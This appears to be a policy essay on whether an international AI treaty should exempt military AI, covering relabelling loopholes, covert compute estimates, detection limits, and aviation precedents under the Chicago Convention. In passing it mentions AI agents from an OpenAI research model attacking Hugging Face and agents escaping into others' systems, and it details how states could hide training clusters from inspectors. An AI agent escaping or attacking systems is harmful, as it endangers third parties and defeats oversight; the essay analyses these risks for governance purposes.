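A contract used to relabel a project as military would not look unusual. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). By September the department had begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Relabelling would be easiest if the exemption depended on a project's declared purpose, and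 harder if the exemption covered only work that the armed forces direct themselves.

### Moving staff and chips into an exempt programme

A government can get round even the stricter test by actually taking over the work. Suppose the agency orders a company to stop training a model. The ministry hires the project's engineers, or gives them security clearances while the company goes on paying them. It then rents the company's idle chips, and the engineers continue the work with the same methods under an official's direction. The company has obeyed the order, and the work is exempt because the ministry really is running it as a military project.

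Stricter civilian rules strengthen this pull. Safety tests that add a few weeks to a project would drive few people into government service, but a halt like the one MIRI's researchers want would leave many engineers without work in their field. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A ministry that recruited a few hundred of the best could therefore keep a serious programme going.

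The United States is already planning facilities that would make such a move easier. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train models on classified data. According to a summary by the Greek news site MyPortal, the training would take place in accredited data centres, and company employees with clearances might get limited access to the data. The Pentagon planned to measure the benefit on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

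The department also asked for $29.5 billion in its 2027 budget for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The machines would replace what the budget documents call "scattered clusters" and would sit in new buildings that meet the rules for handling classified intelligence. An official said they would support AI throughout the federal government as well as the armed forces. If a treaty exempted whatever happens on a military site, civilian agencies' work on these machines would be exempt too.

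Nothing suggests that the Pentagon designed these plans to escape international rules. But if a treaty with an exemption came into force, the government would already have the secure buildings, contracts and cleared staff needed for a transfer.

### Exempt sites as cover

A military site can also hide work that the exemption does not cover. Suppose a treaty exempts military models but not commercial ones, and a state lets a favoured company train a commercial model at an army data centre. From outside, an inspector would see the same buildings, chips and electricity use as if the army were training its own model. To tell the difference, she would have to read the training code and data or test the model, and the exemption forbids that. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap because a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from IAEA inspection to fuel naval reactors.

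This problem also affects the civilian rules because inspectors rely on counting chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, divide enforcement of a limit on computing power into three tasks: checking that monitored data centres comply, sending all new chips to monitored data centres, and finding any that states have hidden. If an agency fails at the last task, they argue, it monitors only the computing power that states choose to show. An exempt site has much the same effect, even if its location is known.

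If a company declared 200,000 chips and inspectors found only 170,000, the gap would be strong evidence of a violation without a military exemption. With an exemption, the government could reply that the air force had borrowed the other 30,000, and the agency could not check. If a model above the limit turned up on a stolen hard drive, the government could likewise say that its armed forces had trained it lawfully. Inspectors could then do their civilian work perfectly and still be unable to prove a violation.

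Rival governments would know this, so a clean inspection report would not reassure them much. Scher and colleagues already expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could undermine a whole agreement. An exemption would give both governments more reason to be suspicious. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large Chinese military complex may conceal a secret project to build artificial general intelligence. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a government running such a project would try to hide the evidence. Nobody outside the complex can refute this kind of argument. A government that found it convincing would have reason to loosen the limits on its own companies, even if the other side had kept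 every promise.

The American armed forces are also putting commercial data centres on military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspections may be much more difficult if AI data centres are part of military installations, because sensitive information is more likely to leak. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a commercial data centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). It chose CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where it tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. The leases run for 50 years, and Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the companies expect to invest billions of dollars in each site.

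The Air Force has offered land at five bases for data centres. Its request for proposals describes them as commercial rather than military, although the Air Force may buy services from them (Mesch 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Even if a treaty kept these data centres under the rules, inspectors would have to cross a base to reach them.

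### How many chips a violation would take

The size of the hidden cluster a state needs depends on the limit it wants to break. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second at the standard precision, but real training runs lose time to moving data between chips and to breakdowns. If the chips average 40 per cent of their maximum speed over a 90-day run, or 7,776,000 seconds, each chip performs 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

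Dividing a limit by that number gives the size of the cluster. The chip counts, costs and power figures below are original calculations, not published estimates. The costs use the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 and leave out buildings, networking and staff. The power figures assume one megawatt per thousand chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. The last column applies their findings about satellite images and other ways of locating data centres.

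| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | $10 million | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | $100 million | 3 MW | Unlikely |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | $1 billion | 33 MW | Probably, unless the state hides it well |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | $10 billion | 325 MW | Almost certainly |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days. A government that ran its chips for a year instead would need only about 80 to pass 10^24 FLOP, or 8,000 to pass 10^26. Running the chips at 80 per cent of their maximum speed would halve the number needed. The calculation assumes that fast connections link the chips so that they can work on one model, and it does not measure how good the model would be. A run just over 10^24 FLOP would break the limit in MIRI's drafts,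 but the resulting model would probably be well behind the best commercial ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with an outright ban above a set limit, which is 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. An exempt project could therefore exceed the strictest limit with one small room of equipment, but would need one of the larger data centres in the world to exceed the loosest.

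Armed forces already have some machines of the relevant size. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in California switched on a supercomputer that *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (Seck, 2026) calls the Pentagon's most powerful. It has 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. If each is worth about two and a half H100s, the machine equals about 180 H100s and would need a little over five months to pass 10^24 FLOP. The Department of Energy has a much larger machine for nuclear weapons research, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its roughly 44,000 AMD processors are each about as fast as an H100 at this precision, so it could pass 10^26 FLOP in under three months if it did nothing else.

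Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that private companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. It puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100s. A cluster with about 2 per cent of that capacity could pass 10^26 FLOP. Most armed forces could therefore get a large cluster fastest by borrowing a small part of a company's capacity.

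A single site on a military base could be big enough. Losey (2025) reports that a project must need more than 100 megawatts to qualify for the Air Force's leases, about as much as 100,000 H100s would use. A state could also divide the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a government might combine small amounts of unreported computing power from declared and undeclared data centres, even if each amount alone would be too small to matter. A modest exempt cluster could supply whatever computing power was still missing.

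### Whether the fear is overstated

One reply is that companies will not give up their civilian business for government contracts, which are small compared with the industry's investment in AI. A company that trained its best model under a military exemption might be unable to sell it to banks and hospitals. Brookings puts US federal commitments to AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026, although the contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

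This is a good argument against the idea that companies would relabel everything they make as military. It is weaker for models that a company never means to sell, and the July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The argument also assumes that civilian sales remain legal. They would under an agency that only tested models, and a company would then lose more by hiding in a military programme than by taking the tests. But if the agency banned further progress, companies could not sell more capable models to civilian customers such as banks, which would leave defence ministries as the only buyers.

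Defenders of an exemption can also argue that legislators would notice and limit military projects because governments have to pay for them. Cost would restrain most states, since a billion dollars' worth of chips is a large purchase for a country with a small defence budget. But it would not restrain the United States, where the AI Arsenal request alone is about thirty times that sum. Budgets are also not always public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) describes a secret request for advanced chips that became public because current and former officials talked to reporters. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already redirecting $800 million from elsewhere. Governments also do not always pay for the data centres. At military bases, private investors pay for them and the armed forces supply the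 land.

There is better evidence that secrecy slows research. American intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon networks that never connect to the internet. In May 2026 these networks had too few of Nvidia's newest chips, so the CIA and the NSA could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for classified work, so more money would not have fixed the shortage quickly. An engineer who left OpenAI to work on such a network would have worse equipment and fewer colleagues to ask for help.

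But that shortage resulted partly from low budgets in earlier years, which the government is now trying to correct, and the agencies needed the chips to run models that companies had already trained. A relabelled project also need not be secret, because an exemption keeps inspectors out without forcing the company to move its work to a classified network. The company could train an exempt model in its usual data centre, with its usual staff, and tell only the agency that the details were confidential. Secrecy therefore makes it harder to move a project into a classified programme, but it does little to prevent relabelling.

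The last reply is that foreign intelligence services would notice large sites even if inspectors could not enter them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this works fairly well for data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody tries to hide them. Such a site produces about ten megawatts of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside, so the 325 needed to pass 10^24 FLOP would fit in four.

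Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a data centre of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They rely on open research, and intelligence services may do better. Investigators have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That limits how large a secret cluster could be, but on the order of a million chips may remain unaccounted for. Investigators can also look for unusual electricity use in power companies' records, but the Army prefers projects on its bases that generate their own power, which would be harder to find this way.

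Better algorithms will probably make detection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach the same level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs 32,500 chips today, one of equal ability would need about 3,600 in two years, a cluster well below the size that satellites can reliably find. An agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide.

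For exempt sites, though, the main difficulty is establishing who is using the data centre. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". A spy or a whistleblower could find out whether the army or a company was training the model. But a government often cannot publish what a spy has told it without exposing the spy, and other states may not believe an accusation without the evidence. Intelligence services are therefore much better at finding a secret data centre than at proving that a known one has broken the rules.

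### Evidence from existing AI law

If defence exclusions tend to become loopholes, the EU's AI Act is the most likely place to see it. Critics predicted abuse both before and after its adoption. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article by ECNL, warned of a "huge regulatory gap" during the negotiations. Computer Weekly reported criticism that the national security exemption gives countries and companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card". EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) includes the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan's recommendations for stricter national safeguards.

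The critics are warning about what the wording permits. None of them names a company that relabelled a civilian system to escape the Act, or a government that moved a project into a defence programme for that purpose, and no documented case of either has come to light.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. The Act dates from 2024, and many of its duties do not apply yet, so few companies have had much to avoid. A company also does not have to tell a regulator that it is relying on the exclusion, so an evasion could leave no public record. The Act mostly requires documents, tests and human oversight, and a company that complies can still sell its product. An agency that banned the largest training runs would give companies and governments a much stronger reason to look for a way round the rules.

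## The Chicago Convention's exclusion of state aircraft

The EU's AI Act is too recent to show how a military exclusion works over decades, but civil aviation has had one since 1944. That December, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel. ICAO's 193 members include the United States, China and Russia, which makes it an attractive model for an AI agency. But Article 3 of the Convention excludes state aircraft, and designs based on ICAO may copy the exclusion, as the IAIO does. Whether they should depends on why the exclusion has been tolerable for aircraft and whether the same reasons apply to AI models.

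### The four clauses of Article 3

Clause (a) limits the Convention to civil aircraft. ICAO's standards for pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation therefore don't bind an air force, though a government may choose to apply them to its own military flights.

Clause (b) classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. The Convention does not define "used" or the three services.

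Clause (c) bars state aircraft from flying over or landing in another country without its permission. Under Article 5, by contrast, an unscheduled civil flight can generally cross a foreign country without asking first. An air force is exempt from ICAO's safety rules but needs permission to fly abroad. The proposed exemptions for military AI include no similar restriction.

Clause (d) contains the only safety duty that Article 3 places on governments for their own aircraft. When they issue regulations for state aircraft, they must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". Sweden proposed the clause during the Chicago conference. Because it covers the issuing of regulations, a government that issued careless ones would clearly breach it, but a single reckless flight under good regulations is less clearly a breach. ICAO has no power to inspect an air force for compliance.

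### How use became the test

Governments tried other ways of identifying military aircraft before they settled on defining them by use. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) traces the attempts back to a diplomatic conference in Paris in 1910, whose delegates defined a public aircraft as one that worked for the state under the orders of a commissioned official. The Paris Convention of 1919, the forerunner of the Chicago Convention, also relied on command, and counted any aircraft as military if its commander was in military service and had been assigned to the flight. It classed state mail planes as state aircraft but treated them as private, so only military, customs and police aircraft were exempt from the ordinary rules. The Chicago Convention kept the same three services.

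Another attempt to separate civil from military aircraft relied on their design. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force, and the victorious powers asked a committee of experts for rules to tell the two kinds of aircraft apart. The committee said this was impossible, but the powers insisted, and after months of debate the experts produced the "Nine Rules" of 1922, based on features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon met the same criteria, and the powers later abandoned the rules. A treaty that tried to identify military AI models by their size or ability would have the same problem.

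The American draft at Chicago would have excluded military, naval, customs and police aircraft as such. The drafting committee changed this to aircraft "used in" those services and left no official record of its reasons. Its chairman, John Cooper, wrote in 1949 that the drafters knew the language was vague but thought it more practical than earlier attempts at definition. He held that an aircraft's status depends on what it is doing at the time. ICAO's secretariat agreed in its study, and treated ownership, registration and markings only as evidence of use. This test suits aircraft because the same one can carry tourists one day and troops the next.

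### Hard cases

Suppose an army charters an airliner to fly 200 soldiers to a war. The aircraft has a civil registration, an airline owns it and civilians fly it, but under the use test it is probably a state aircraft because the flight's only purpose is military. If the same soldiers had bought seats on a scheduled flight full of holidaymakers, the aircraft would have stayed civil. Weapons in the hold don't settle the question by themselves. The secretariat suggests weighing eleven factors, including the cargo, the passengers, the secrecy of the flight, who controls it and whether it is heading for a conflict, but gives them no fixed weights.

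If the charter is a state aircraft, it needs permission from every country it crosses, and a government that hasn't given permission may treat it as an intruder. The 1970 and 1971 treaties against hijacking and sabotage don't apply to it. Airline pilots worried that they might be flying state aircraft without knowing it, and from 1986 their international federation pressed ICAO for clearer rules. In 1989 member states voted down one of the federation's requests by 25 to 21.

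An intelligence service's private jet is harder to classify, because intelligence isn't one of the three listed services. After 2001 the CIA moved prisoners between countries on chartered jets that flew as civil aircraft, so it didn't have to ask each government for the permission that a state aircraft needs. According to ICAO's secretariat, the predominant view is that the list is complete. On that view, a jet that took analysts to a conference would be civil even if a spy agency paid for it. A jet carrying prisoners under guard looks much more like a police or military flight, and its secrecy also suggests that it is a state aircraft.

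Governments have disagreed about whether particular flights were state aircraft. In October 1985 American fighters forced down an EgyptAir plane carrying people suspected of links to the hijacking of the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot considered the flight a civil charter. The US government called the plane a state aircraft because the mission was secret, served only a state purpose and had armed military personnel on board. Four months later Israeli fighters intercepted a Libyan airliner with Syrian officials on board. Israel argued that it was a state aircraft, while Libya produced its civil registration and airworthiness certificates. ICAO's governing Council condemned Israel for an act against civil aviation. Both times, the government that stopped the plane had the most to gain from calling it a state aircraft, because the Convention would then not protect the plane.

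Lawyers and governments still disagree on several points:

- **Whether the list is complete.** The opposing argument is that governments would never have agreed to put all their other official flights, such as those of presidents, under ICAO's rules.
- **Whether registration should decide.** Pakistan's representative preferred registration when the Council discussed the study in 1993. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, took a similar view in 2001. Under its rule, quoted in the reference article *State Aircraft*, any aircraft on a military register counts as military, even if it is carrying paying passengers.
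- **How to treat mixed flights.** Canada's representative found the use test clear enough except for flights that are partly civil and partly for the state.
- **Who decides.** Argentina's representative valued the vagueness because it left the choice to each state. Russia's did not want states to interpret the rule alone, and warned that this had led to tragedy before.

Definitions also vary in national law. An Australian act (Australian Government, 1960) counted the country's own aircraft as state aircraft if they belonged to the defence force or were commanded by one of its members, but classified foreign aircraft by use. A foreign customs plane could therefore count as a state aircraft when an identical Australian one did not.

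Almost all these disputes concern flights that one party called civil and another called military. ICAO's secretariat noted that people rarely worried about the opposite mistake, treating a civil flight as a state flight. Operators want civil status because it makes crossing borders easier and brings the protection of several treaties. AI developers would have the opposite incentive, because military status would bring the lighter rules. They might therefore relabel civil projects as military, even though civil flights have rarely been relabelled this way in eighty years of aviation.

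### What the exclusion has cost

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace while flying from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers had apparently taken it for an American reconnaissance plane. Because the fighter was a state aircraft, the Convention's only rule for it was due regard for the safety of civil aircraft.

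ICAO's members responded in 1984 with an additional article, Article 3 *bis*, under which states must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". The duty falls on the state itself, whether the weapon is on a fighter or on the ground. The exclusion of state aircraft remained, so fighters stayed outside ICAO's standards. The article also leaves intact states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. Governments were slow to accept even this amendment, which needed 102 ratifications, had only 70 by October 1993, and came into force in 1998.

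The first ruling on the article concerned Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which was destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A joint investigation team from five countries concluded that a Russian-made Buk surface-to-air missile had hit the plane, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). Australia and the Netherlands brought a complaint to ICAO's Council in March 2022, and Russia stopped taking part in the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. ICAO noted in its announcement that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

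Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. It relies on Article 89, which preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war, and which Russia calls a "military exclusion clause". The Council had read the clause more narrowly. In its view, neither force that complies with the UN Charter nor military operations that comply with the laws of war breach Article 3 *bis*. This implies that unlawful force can. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) argues that a state which starts a war of aggression should not be able to use the war to suspend its own obligations. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

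These two disasters are weak evidence against the exclusion. Both involved a decision to fire at an aircraft, and an ICAO certificate for the fighter or its pilot would probably not have prevented either. They are stronger evidence of weak enforcement, since the Council took almost eleven years to find a breach and Russia rejected its authority. Article 89 would be an especially bad clause to copy into an AI treaty, because it also applies when a state declares a national emergency and tells the Council. A government could use such a clause to suspend limits on its models during a crisis, when it would be most tempted to rush.

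### The collision near Washington

The third disaster involved an exemption in American rules rather than Article 3, but it shows in more detail what happens when armed forces and civilians share a space under different rules. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Since 2020 aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position through ADS-B, a system whose signals other aircraft can receive directly. Military aircraft on sensitive government missions are exempt. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, but the defence department considered its flight path sensitive because of the routes and landing sites.

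The helicopter wasn't broadcasting, but investigators did not blame the exemption for the deaths. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), by Homendy, who chairs the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because radar was already tracking the helicopter and the airliner had no equipment to receive the signal. The probable cause began with the decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian regulator, to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and 13 to the Army or a defence department board.

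The investigation found a problem that the exemption may have helped to hide. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to the mode that should have started the broadcast, although Army procedure forbade changing modes in flight. The helicopter still did not broadcast because the transponder's settings were wrong, and had probably been wrong since its installation in April 2023. McKenny (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that seven other helicopters in the battalion had not broadcast since 2023 either, and that the Army didn't know. The unit normally did not broadcast on missions, so a helicopter with a faulty transponder looked the same as one following orders. The Army had no regular check that would have told them apart, and the NTSB recommended one at least once a year.

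A military AI laboratory could fail in the same way. If it never reports incidents to an agency because it is exempt, neither the agency nor the laboratory's own ministry can tell whether its monitoring software caught nothing because nothing happened or because someone had misconfigured it two years earlier.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Military and civil aircraft use the same airspace, and military and civilian AI models similarly share the internet when they are connected to it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through ordinary connections, and a military agent with internet access could do the same. A model on an isolated network is more like an aircraft that never leaves a closed military range.

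Civil and military aircraft are also easier to tell apart than civil and military AI models. A fighter doesn't look like an airliner. Transport planes can be either, but each can do only one job at a time, so an official can usually apply the use test by examining a single flight. With a model, the official would have to apply the test to thousands of copies running at once, and the results still would not show whether the training run that produced them was civil or military.

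The biggest difference is that outsiders can observe aircraft more easily than AI models. Radar detects an aircraft whether or not its crew cooperates, so outsiders can reconstruct much of what exempt aircraft do. After the Washington collision, the NTSB counted 348 encounters within 500 feet between airliners and helicopters on two routes since 2018. It also found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Military users accounted for about 79 per cent of the helicopter tracks. These data existed before the accident, though nobody had acted on them. No instrument records near misses by AI models in this way, so outsiders depend on laboratories to report them, as Hugging Face depended on OpenAI.

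Air accidents do local damage, and the worst kill hundreds of people. The AI incidents of 2026 were also limited, but a system that spread across networks would not stop at a border. Article 3(c) helps to keep military aviation local by letting each state refuse entry to foreign military aircraft, and radar lets the state detect those that enter without permission. A government could demand that foreign military AI agents stay off its networks, but it would often fail to notice them, and intelligence services that spy on foreign networks would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

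Interference with satellite navigation resembles the AI problem more than collisions do, because it can affect many flights at once and comes from a transmitter that air traffic radar doesn't show. In 2025 ICAO's Council described a "serious and continuous risk" to civil aviation from interference originating in Russia. The Council decided to write to member states, keep the matter under review and work with the UN's telecommunications agency. These are modest responses, and an AI agency without authority over military laboratories might have little more to offer if dangerous agents came from one of them.

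Air forces also have a reason to be careful that AI laboratories only partly share. A collision usually kills the military crew too, and both sides need to know where the other aircraft is. A laboratory whose agents escape into someone else's systems may suffer no harm.

### Whether "due regard" could mean anything for military AI

A clause that merely asked governments to have due regard for civilians when writing rules for military AI would achieve little, because AI has no civil rulebook as settled as aviation's. "Due regard" has some meaning for aircraft because armed forces can compare their conduct with detailed civil rules. American military instructions, for example, let a crew over the high seas leave normal air traffic procedures only under conditions such as clear weather or radar that can keep it away from other aircraft. The crew is then responsible for avoiding the collisions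 that the civil procedures are meant to prevent. Until an agency or a group of regulators writes comparable rules for AI, nobody can say how far a military laboratory may depart from them.

The aviation cases suggest duties that would not require a ministry to reveal what its models are for. A treaty could require a state to tell others at once when an agent escapes or someone steals a dangerous model's weights. Like an aircraft's position broadcast, the notice could warn others without describing the mission. The treaty could also require the state to check every year that its monitoring and shutdown systems work, as the NTSB wants the Army to do with transponders, and to certify the result. The United States has already accepted the principle of a working off switch in its 2023 declaration on military AI. Article 3 *bis* shows how a treaty can forbid a particular harm without regulating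 the equipment. An AI treaty might similarly ban letting autonomous agents attack hospitals or power grids.

Each duty would be weaker than its aviation counterpart because outsiders could rarely tell whether a state had complied. Air traffic controllers can use radar to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position, but if a state didn't report an escaped AI agent, outsiders might assume that none had escaped. Ministries would also be tempted to classify the incidents that most needed reporting.

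Accident investigation is a more useful precedent. The Army was exempt from broadcasting but not from the NTSB's inquiry. Civilian investigators read the helicopter's recorders, tested the altimeters of other helicopters in the battalion and heard testimony from the brigade's commander. American law required this, though international law did not, since the Convention's rules on accident investigation don't cover state aircraft. The Army's other missions stayed secret. An AI treaty could give outside investigators similar access whenever a military model harms civilians, especially in another country. Governments may find that easier to accept than routine inspection, but investigators would first have to know that the model was a military one.

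## Full exemption, partial exemption and full coverage compared

Several arrangements lie between a full military exemption and full coverage. Negotiators comparing them have to weigh a better chance that the United States and China join against the danger left outside the agency's oversight. A short calculation makes this trade-off clearer, although nobody knows the right numbers to use.

### The break-even condition

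The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the two powers join an agency with a full military exemption.
- *q* is the chance that they join an agency without one.
- *s* is the share of the total risk that comes from military programmes.
- *d* is the share of civilian risk that moves into exempt programmes, through relabelling or transfers of staff and chips.

Suppose that an agency achieves nothing unless both powers join, and that its rules work equally well wherever they apply. Under full coverage the rules reach all of the risk, so the expected share of risk under the rules is q. An exemption removes the military share, which leaves 1 − s. Some of the civilian risk then moves out of reach, which leaves (1 − s)(1 − d). The exemption therefore does better when

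p(1 − s)(1 − d) > q.

The strength of the rules does not affect the comparison. If they remove 80 per cent of the risk they cover, for example, both sides shrink by the same factor.

In Case A, p is 0.5, q is 0.1, s is 0.2 and d is 0.3. The exemption scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, almost three times the 0.1 for full coverage. In Case B, p is 0.3, q is 0.2, s is 0.3 and d is 0.4. The exemption scores 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, which is lower than the 0.2 for full coverage. All these numbers are illustrative. The diplomatic record since 2023 is compatible with either set of values for p and q, and no one has measured s or d.

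The condition is easier to use as a ratio, so the table shows how many times more likely the powers must be to join with an exemption than without one for the exemption to be worthwhile.

| Military share of risk (s) | No civilian risk moves (d = 0) | 30% moves (d = 0.3) | 50% moves (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Someone who thinks that neither government would ever admit inspectors to a military laboratory puts q near zero, and should favour an exemption at almost any value of s and d. But if Washington's real objection is to rules for its companies, an exemption would hardly change its decision. With p at 0.12 and q at 0.1, the ratio of p to q is only 1.2, and the exemption comes out worse in every cell of the table but one. The dispute therefore depends more on how much an exemption would raise the chance that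 the powers join than on how likely they are to join.

Negotiators could also try to raise q by other means. The main inducement Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is access to advanced chips. If that offer raised q from 0.1 to 0.3 in Case A without changing p, full coverage would narrowly come out ahead. But chips would also attract governments to an agency with an exemption. If the offer added 0.2 to both p and q, the exemption would still lead by 0.39 to 0.3. To favour full coverage, the other members would have to reserve the chips for states that accept it.

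### Where the simple version misleads

The assumption that rules work equally well everywhere favors full coverage, because inspectors would probably achieve less in a weapons laboratory than in a company. If they removed only half as much of the risk at military sites in Case B, full coverage would score 0.17 and still beat the exemption. If they achieved nothing there, companies could hide work on military sites just as they could under an exemption. The score would then fall to 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084, which is lower than the exemption's because the exemption brings in more members.

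Assuming that an agency without the two powers is useless makes the exemption look better. Suppose instead that this smaller agency does a fifth as much good as a complete one, and that an exemption reduces the reach of both by the same proportion. In Case A the exemption then scores 0.34 and full coverage 0.28. Most of the exemption's lead disappears because failing to attract the powers does less harm when the other members can achieve something on their own.

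The formula also treats joining as a single event, although a government can join and later leave or cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause in frontier development between two rival countries could last. In its main example, the leading country is six months ahead when both stop. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so two years into the pause the follower would need only 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, the other country has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work even at the start.

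Gan describes his numbers as illustrative and does not model a military exemption. But an exemption would probably make monitoring more expensive, since each side would have to watch the other's military sites without entering them. An exemption could therefore make governments more likely to join but the agreement less likely to last. In the formula, p and q should stand for the chance that the powers join the agreement and stay in it.

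### When risks do not add up

Suppose civilian programmes carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster and military programmes a 2 per cent chance, and that the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2 per cent, so the total risk is 11.8 per cent. This is slightly less than 12 per cent because chances of disaster, unlike carbon emissions, can't just be added together. The table assumes that the rules cut any risk they cover by 80 per cent.

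| Arrangement | Civilian risk still under the rules | Civilian risk moved to exempt programmes | Military risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 10% (no rules) | None | 2% | 11.8% |
| Exemption, nothing moves | 2% | None | 2% | 4.0% |
| Exemption, half the civilian risk moves | 1% | 5% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Full coverage | 2% | None | 0.4% | 2.4% |

If civilian projects stay where they are, an exemption removes modestly less risk than full coverage, and it would be worthwhile if it made the powers at least 1.2 times as likely to join. If half the civilian risk moves into exempt military programmes, the exemption removes 4 percentage points of risk and full coverage removes 9.4, so the exemption would have to make the powers about 2.4 times as likely to join to be worthwhile. In this example, preventing evasion matters more than covering the military programmes themselves.

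The simple formula gives almost the same answers here because, when risks are small, the total probability of disaster is close to their sum. Gan gives the example of a 1 per cent danger each month. Over a year the monthly dangers sum to 12 per cent, but the probability of disaster is about 11 per cent, because a disaster can only happen in a month that the world reaches safely. The gap widens quickly as the danger grows, and Gan's own scenario, borrowed from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down.

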